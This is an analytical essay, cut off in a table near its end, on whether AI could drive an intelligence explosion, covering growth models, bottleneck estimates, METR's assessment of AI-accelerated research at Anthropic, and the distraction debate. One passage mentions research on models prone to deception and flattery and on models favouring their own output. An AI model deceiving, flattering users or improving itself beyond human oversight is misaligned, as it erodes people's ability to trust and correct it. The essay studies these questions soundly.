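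Bostrom also describes ways a new AI might improve quickly. Its owners could run it on more hardware, or let an AI trained on a small database read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think that they would continue for long. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has improved our own abilities only to a limited extent. Language models have since improved a great deal by training on more text, but a library can provide that gain only once. Bostrom's remaining suggestions, such as a single insight that produces superintelligence in one step, are possible, but he gives no evidence that they are likely.

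### Four reasons for doubt

Besides the slow growth of intelligence relative to hardware, Thorstad gives four reasons to doubt explosive growth. One is that sustained hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary prediction, so people should give it little credence until its defenders produce strong evidence. His example is world population, which grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model projected that the population would become infinite by 2026 if this continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

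The example also gives defenders some support. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Hyperbolic growth can evidently last a very long time and increase a quantity by a huge factor before it stops.

A second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. People catch the fish near the surface first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Thorstad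 expects the same difficulty to affect any researcher, human or artificial, because it lies mainly in the problems themselves. Artificial researchers might still cope better than people with the amount of knowledge a modern scientist has to master.

Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If developing a new AI takes 100 days, and 10 of those days go to work that nobody can speed up, then development can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest takes no time. AI progress depends on mines, factories and power stations as well as programming, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

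Finally, growth runs into physical and financial limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much energy passes through them. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has.

The last two reasons still leave room for a large acceleration. Making AI research ten times faster would be dramatic even if it could never go faster than that. Physical limits mean that growth must stop eventually, but it could stop well above the human level. These limits also apply mainly to hardware, while many current defenders expect an explosion in software, with AI finding better ways to use existing chips. The growing difficulty of research affects software too, and whether AI can overcome it depends on how fast the difficulty grows.

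### When can researchers multiply faster than ideas run out?

Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders already include this difficulty in their models. The standard equation comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to model technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI, A is efficiency, or how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power ("compute"), and dA/dt is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how quickly ideas become harder to find.

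If the number of human researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is δ · L^λ · A^(−β). This falls as A rises, so progress slows down. The result changes if AI does the research. Let C be the compute available for it. AI labour is then L = C · A, because an AI that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this for L gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

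If C is fixed, how A grows depends on its exponent, r = 1 + λ − β. When λ exceeds β, r is greater than 1 and growth is singular, meaning A reaches infinity at a finite date. When λ equals β, growth is exponential. When β exceeds λ, growth is slower than exponential.

Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, this factor is about 0.84, so the doublings take 1 year, 0.84 years, 0.71 years and so on. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take 5.2 years, and A reaches infinity after 6.3 years. With the two values swapped, the factor is about 1.19, so the doublings take 1 year, 1.19 years, 1.41 years and so on, and a thousandfold gain takes almost 25 years.

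Ideas become harder to find in both cases, so that fact alone can't refute an explosion. Semiconductors are a good illustration. While their research productivity was falling eighteenfold, chips went through about 21 doublings and research effort through only about four. If the supply of researchers had grown in step with the chips, it would have far outrun the growing difficulty of the research. (In reality a chip industry also needs new factories, which the equation leaves out.)

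The equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the equation may also overestimate the acceleration, because it assumes that enough researchers can make up for any lack of ability. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

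Economists have had a similar debate about economic output. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined whether AI that can replace human workers would produce explosive growth, meaning about 30 percent a year. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a Foundation for American Innovation essay on their work, objects that such models are too sensitive to small differences in returns. Growth fades if returns are slightly too low, and output goes to infinity if they are slightly higher. The essay still predicts an intelligence explosion and questions only whether the economy would follow. But its objection applies equally to an equation whose result depends on whether λ is larger than β.

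### How close the estimates are to the threshold

Researchers can't easily measure λ and β separately, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β by dividing the growth rate of AI's efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Growth is singular exactly when this ratio is above 1. That happens if efficiency has been doubling more often than effort, and AI researchers could then in principle multiply fast enough to sustain the acceleration.

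In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill have also published estimates. Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one, based mainly on the falling amount of compute that models need to reach a fixed score on a science test.

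| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the compute needed to run models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

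Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Small choices of method can move an estimate across that threshold. Tadepalli estimates the growth in research effort from the growth in staff at AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also counts the compute used for experiments and assumes that effort triples each year. With that figure, Tadepalli's central value would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. The paper's own estimate is exactly 1, because it assumes that efficiency also tripled each year.

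Tadepalli also adds a condition that bears on Thorstad's bottlenecks. In this model, a software explosion requires AI both to become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. If people must always do a tenth of the work, their speed will eventually limit the research, but that limit rises as their share shrinks. Using METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This assumes that the difficulty of a research task depends only on how long it takes a person. The estimate is less reliable if a short decision about which question to pursue can be harder to automate than a week of programming.

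To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy to estimate that probability. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI is becoming more efficient. No explosions occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains, compared with 85 percent of runs in the fifth with the fastest.

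Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the feedback loop can already sustain itself. They measured capability on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of AI. They calculated that the loop becomes self-sustaining if a one-point gain on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Reports from AI developers suggest a figure of about 9 percent since early 2025. This is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, but the figure appears to be rising. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds that progress has not reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

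Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which end when AI has used up the improvements it is good at making. For example, if a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double the program's speed. They expect AI to help most with tasks where a computer can easily check the result, such as making a program run faster, and less with tasks such as inventing a new type of model. Progress on the easier tasks would then stall until AI also became good at the harder ones.

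### Would a shortage of chips stop the acceleration?

The growth equation treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if thinking and experiments depend on each other, better software could speed up progress only until compute ran short. How long that would take depends on the strength of this dependence, for which Epoch AI knew of no good estimate.

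Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to supply one. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for scarce compute, for instance through better-designed experiments, and an explosion again requires only that λ exceed β. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits the speed of research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

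They inferred the number from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. On this estimate, a shortage of compute would not prevent an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis, this time assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. The largest models were growing faster than compute prices were falling, so each such experiment became more expensive. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking brings no progress without more large experiments.

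So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments can replace large ones. The data also include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. In one check that calculates the price of compute differently, even the first estimate drops to 0.89, just below the threshold.

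Cunningham and colleagues discuss another reason compute could hold progress back. Recent improvements in algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. If algorithmic improvements generally work this way, an AI that discovered better methods might gain little from them until its owners bought more chips. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models only because their companies were building large models. If their supply of chips were fixed, they might look for and find other methods.

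Tadepalli's simulations leave all of this out, since they cover only whether AI can replace human thinking. If research does need ever larger experiments, the 49 percent figure is too high. But assuming that the supply of compute stays fixed understates the potential for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns money that can pay for more chips. A compute bottleneck would therefore make AI progress depend on how fast the chip supply grows, but wouldn't stop it. That growth faces obstacles too, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

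### How short can a generation be?

The growth equation also assumes that each tiny improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a better AI is of no use until someone has designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time and argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it. A round of AI development can last months or years, whereas a round of audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to treat the feedback as continuous.

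Ord proves that when feedback comes in rounds, growth is singular, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time, only if the gains add up without limit and the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough. If each is half as long as the one before, their sum is finite. Generation times of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit.

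Growth is singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. If generation times shrink too slowly, no gain per round is large enough to make growth singular. Ord gives an example in which A is multiplied by 2^A every round. If A starts at 1, it becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, then a number with more than 600 digits. Even this growth is not singular if the generation times are 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. In the ordinary growth equation, all growth faster than exponential is singular. Ord argues that when feedback comes in rounds, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular becomes the normal case.

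The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of singular growth in 1985. In it, AI takes over the research that keeps Moore's law going. Each time computers double in speed, the AI works twice as fast and needs half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes 2 years, computing speed reaches infinity in 4 years, by the same sum as in Chalmers's example of ever faster successors.

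Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months (0.25 years), because people still have to make and install the new chips. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, and every later one takes 0.25 years. Speed never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of doublings fit into any period. But the ten doublings that make a thousandfold gain take 5.25 years, compared with 20 years if every doubling took two years. A millionfold gain takes 7.75 years instead of 40.

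The same limit would rule out Bostrom's timetable. In his model, the last doubling before the thousandfold mark takes less than a day. A project could keep to that schedule only if it could design, train and test a new system within hours, or if each new system were vastly better than the last.

Some rounds of improvement can take only seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But better training methods take months, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. Ord expects the short rounds to run out of useful improvements quickly if nothing else changes, so he doubts that the overall generation time could get close to zero.

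He considers it quite plausible that growth would go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times shrink and growth is faster than exponential. When they can't shrink any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Eventually it levels off, perhaps because the chips or algorithms have reached their limits, or because some skills can't be learned from the available training data.

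This rules out infinite growth and any forecast that depends on generation times approaching zero, but not very fast growth that later levels off, which could be enough for the superintelligence argument. Ord points out that AI research running at a steady ten times its present speed would produce a decade's worth of progress every year, even without an explosion. If progress levelled off only after several years at that pace, governments and safety researchers would have had little time to react. If it levelled off after a few months, most of Thorstad's scepticism would be justified, because AI would be somewhat better than it would otherwise have been but not incomparably more capable than humans.

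Ord shows that the returns to research over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because returns may change later. He suggests it may be good policy to require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

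## How far has AI come in improving AI?

The simplest reason to call the intelligence explosion speculative is that nobody has seen one. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, written in late November, El Louadi (2025) argued that no AI system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper. El Louadi wrote that experiments attempting it had made modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that human researchers had conceived every major advance in AI model design between 2023 and 2025. Progress had also followed smooth curves, without the upward bend expected if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

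Two charts in the article are weaker evidence than they look. One shows models' error rates falling along a smooth curve, but El Louadi calculated that curve from the growth in computing power, using a known relation between computing power and errors. It would have been just as smooth if AI had been doing half the research. The other chart compares research spending with annual gains on a multiple-choice test called MMLU. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, and the best models were already near the top, so the gains had to shrink.

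El Louadi's claim also depends on the word "autonomous". Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which AI helps to build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work. In that sense it began years ago. Researchers used AI to find better ways of training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way of multiplying matrices in 2022. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that no such system exists yet, and nothing published by early December 2026 contradicts this. El Louadi's claim therefore still holds in the strict sense, but AI progressed much of the way from the broad sense to the strict one in 2026.

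### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code before February 2025 and more than 80 percent by May 2026. Anthropic reported in the prospectus for its stock market listing that Claude's share of code contributions passed 90 percent in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

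The prospectus doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and it doesn't state how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections. Infobae also cites AI News Today's remark that the number serves as advertising, since Anthropic sells the programming tool that wrote the code. When an earlier figure put code per engineer at eight times the 2024 level, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores their quality.

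Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is meant to cover research as well as programming. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

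Anthropic's own models did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that letting AI evaluate AI's work is risky. Epoch AI (2026) found evidence of that risk in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where models preferred their own output to better work by people. If the raters had the same bias, the 26 percent figure is too high. A constant bias would not explain the steep rise since February, though, so the trend is more trustworthy than the figure itself.

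The amount of AI labour has grown even faster than AI's share of the work. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company had 5,300 employees, so the agents outnumbered them several times over. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the value of this internal use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

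### How much faster the research goes

This labour matters to premise 2 only if it makes models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether it does. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

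The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause this acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate as 80 percent.

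So the bend that El Louadi could not find in 2025 had appeared at one company within a year. It is hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with the model Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that hard to argue. They also raised the estimate from the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5.

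Causes other than AI may account for more of the acceleration than METR supposes. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to more than five times as many by September 2026, and METR itself thinks such causes played a large role in late 2025. The baseline rate, from 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow. And Epoch AI's index favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI's report on real work suggests that a model can gain a lot on the index without becoming equally useful to researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but Astra averaged 65 percent on tasks from the staff's own work, 17 points below Fable.

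Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates. In informal polls, they put their own productivity with the newest internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats such answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Even if the staff are right, their estimate is compatible with METR's. If AI made half of the research 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the other half, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic describes such a bottleneck in code review, where people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

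A doubled pace looks modest next to a 250-fold increase in the use of Claude. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because sales and operations staff use Claude too, and the work it did in September may only show up in later models. Still, they fit steep diminishing returns better than a gain in speed proportionate to the increase in AI labour.

Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster.

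METR's finding is good evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Premise 2 also requires the faster research to produce AI that speeds up research again. METR considers this a significant risk because it saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. The company said in an amended prospectus that it might reach this threshold imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early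 warning threshold.

### Running experiments and choosing them

AI is already better than people at some research tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they are no reason to expect real training runs to become 52 times faster, but the comparison between models is fair.

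In another experiment, Anthropic gave agents an open question in AI safety about how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero matched the weak supervisor's performance, and 100 percent matched that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

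In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to fix ten measurable faults in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, which were scored using public tests. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. They also worked on a test that the agents had not trained for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve the results.

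That last result suggests that agents may no longer need expert guidance once a problem has a score, but someone still has to decide which problems are worth scoring. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, against an estimated 77 percent for people. On 92 pairs, a model that only guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 19 times in 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. A November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026), found two newer models near chance and one below it. A score slightly below chance means little on so few pairs, but the lack of any improvement is more informative because models were improving quickly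 on other tests over the same months.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

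Anthropic has more encouraging evidence from 129 moments it selected because its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation. It gave models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model's idea was better than the researcher's. The best model's idea was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' ideas were judged better only about 20 percent of the time. Models may become able to catch researchers' mistakes before they can replace good researchers.

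Anthropic replies that judgement of this kind may matter less than people think. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude did all of that and people only set the direction, each researcher could steer far more work. This is a persuasive argument that research will go faster, but a weaker one for an explosion, because the process could go only as fast as people can set directions and judge results. Anthropic also thinks judgement could be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. The rise from 51 to 64 percent on its own test is slight evidence for this, but TASTE shows no such gain.

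### Do the mathematical proofs change the picture?

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). By his own account, relayed in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. He published the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

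A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and many other results in computer science relied on it. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

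These results bear most directly on premise 3, that improvement can continue far beyond the human level. In mathematics, systems trained largely on human work have passed the level of the best humans, though it was reasonable to suspect they would stop at about that level. Generations of experts had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. El Louadi's description of AI models as "narrow" also looks dated, at least if it implies that they can't produce important new ideas.

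But a proof about prime numbers doesn't make the next Claude any better. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is closer to computing practice, but it concerns how running times grow as problems become very large, which doesn't by itself give anyone a faster way to train a model. An intelligence explosion is also a claim about how the speed of progress changes from one generation of AI to the next, and a single achievement is evidence about only one moment. Human researchers with ever more chips could have built a system that proved the Riemann hypothesis even if AI had contributed nothing to AI research.

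Mathematical proofs can also be checked automatically, unlike most research. OpenAI's refutation, like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, came in a form that Lean can check. An AI can try thousands of approaches, discard those that fail the check and learn from those that pass. Epoch AI published its disappointing results on ordinary research tasks three days before Alpöge released the proof. This contrast fits Ord's suggestion that AI may level off where no automatic check exists. The proofs therefore make rapid gains seem more likely in the checkable parts of AI research, such as faster training code, but provide little evidence about the rest.

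### What would count as evidence of an explosion?

More code, higher estimates from staff or another famous theorem would add little evidence of an accelerating loop, because all of these are possible without one. The measurements in the table would better show whether there is one.

| Measurement | For an explosion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement | It doubles again, and sooner than the last time, without faster growth in staff or chips | It stays at about twice the old rate or falls back |
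| AI's share of research | The pace keeps rising as AI leads more of the work | AI leads most of the work but the pace hardly changes |
| Research judgement | New models approach human scores on TASTE and meet Epoch AI's staff standard | Scores stay flat while models improve on checkable tasks |
| Generation time | Each successor takes less time to design, train and test than the one before | The time stops shrinking at some months |

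The first answer may come from the second row. Claude's share of AL4 work rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. If that share reaches three quarters and Anthropic's models still improve at only twice the old rate, something other than a shortage of researchers is limiting progress, and sceptics such as Thorstad will have been right about bottlenecks.

Generation time is harder to judge from what companies publish. According to The Indian Express, METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October 2026. Gaps of a month or two would be very short if each model had helped to build the next. But companies can develop several models at once, and outsiders can't tell from the date training ended when work on a model began. Ord wants the leading companies to report this information.

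Some people at the companies have made predictions specific enough to be proven wrong. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's research institute, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028, an AI will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself when told to, completely autonomously. That would refute the strict form of El Louadi's objection, though an explosion would still require the successor to do the same job faster or better. If people are still choosing the problems and judging the results after 2028, premise 1 will look less secure than Clark thinks.

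Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus, according to Infobae, that data on its pace of development reach the company with a delay, so it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Outsiders would learn of it even later. The fact that nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion is less reassuring than it was when people did nearly all the work.

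## Does talk of superintelligence draw attention away from present harms?

Critics most often blame warnings about superintelligence for causing distraction. They argue that attention to existential risk from AI takes attention and resources away from present harms. To show this, they need evidence that people would do more about, say, biased algorithms if they heard less about extinction. The effect could differ among the public, researchers, lawmakers, donors and journalists.

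### Seventeen years of the complaint

This complaint predates today's AI. In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of leading researchers to consider AI's long-term effects. The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel thought that the public, futurists and science fiction writers dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked the ordinary challenges of putting AI to use. It wanted scientists to explain why the radical outcomes were unlikely and to refocus attention on "actionable, shorter-term challenges", including protecting privacy and preparing for malware that could study its victims.

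The panel did not call the radical ideas harmful, and some members wanted more research on them, starting with a better definition of an intelligence explosion. It met when AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing divide between researchers focused on the short term and those focused on the long term, and calls both critically important.

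Crawford and Calo (2016) wrote in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of AI systems already in use. ProPublica journalists had found that software used by judges wrongly flagged black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. A system for predicting complications of pneumonia had advised doctors to send asthma patients home. Its training records contained few such patients because the hospital automatically moved them to intensive care. Researchers had no agreed way to measure the effects of such systems on people over time.

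The gap was real, but Crawford and Calo give little reason to blame it on fears about the future. They observe that even researchers who rejected the singularity supported using relatively untested AI in social institutions. Enthusiasm for AI explains this support better than fear of AI does.

According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, a *Nature* editorial once defended the "legitimate concerns" of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about AI after a think tank gave them a mock award for Luddites. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Nature* responded the next month with an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which argued that doomsday talk fuels competition between nations, to the benefit of technology companies, and lets a "homogeneous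 group of company executives and technologists" dominate the debate.

The editorial also called on governments to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and representatives of the communities at risk, to consultations such as the 2023 UK summit. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes this demand disapprovingly. The demand is more concrete than the complaint about lost attention, because anyone can check who was invited.

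The largest wave of extinction warnings so far came in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent.

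Critics repeated the charge within weeks. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) named environmental damage from data centres and job losses as the real harms from which such warnings distract. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, added that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that the constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse, mainly by enriching AI companies. But Axios notes that Americans were souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction entered the mainstream conversation, so the public had noticed those harms before the warnings could distract from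 them.

### Four ways the talk might distract

Swoboda and colleagues turned the popular versions of the claim of distraction into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and its second is that these effects distract from the harm AI does today. For each effect, they examined whether it occurs, whether the talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone.

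| Alleged effect | Does it occur? | Does the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry | Not necessarily. The money could also pay for work on present harms |
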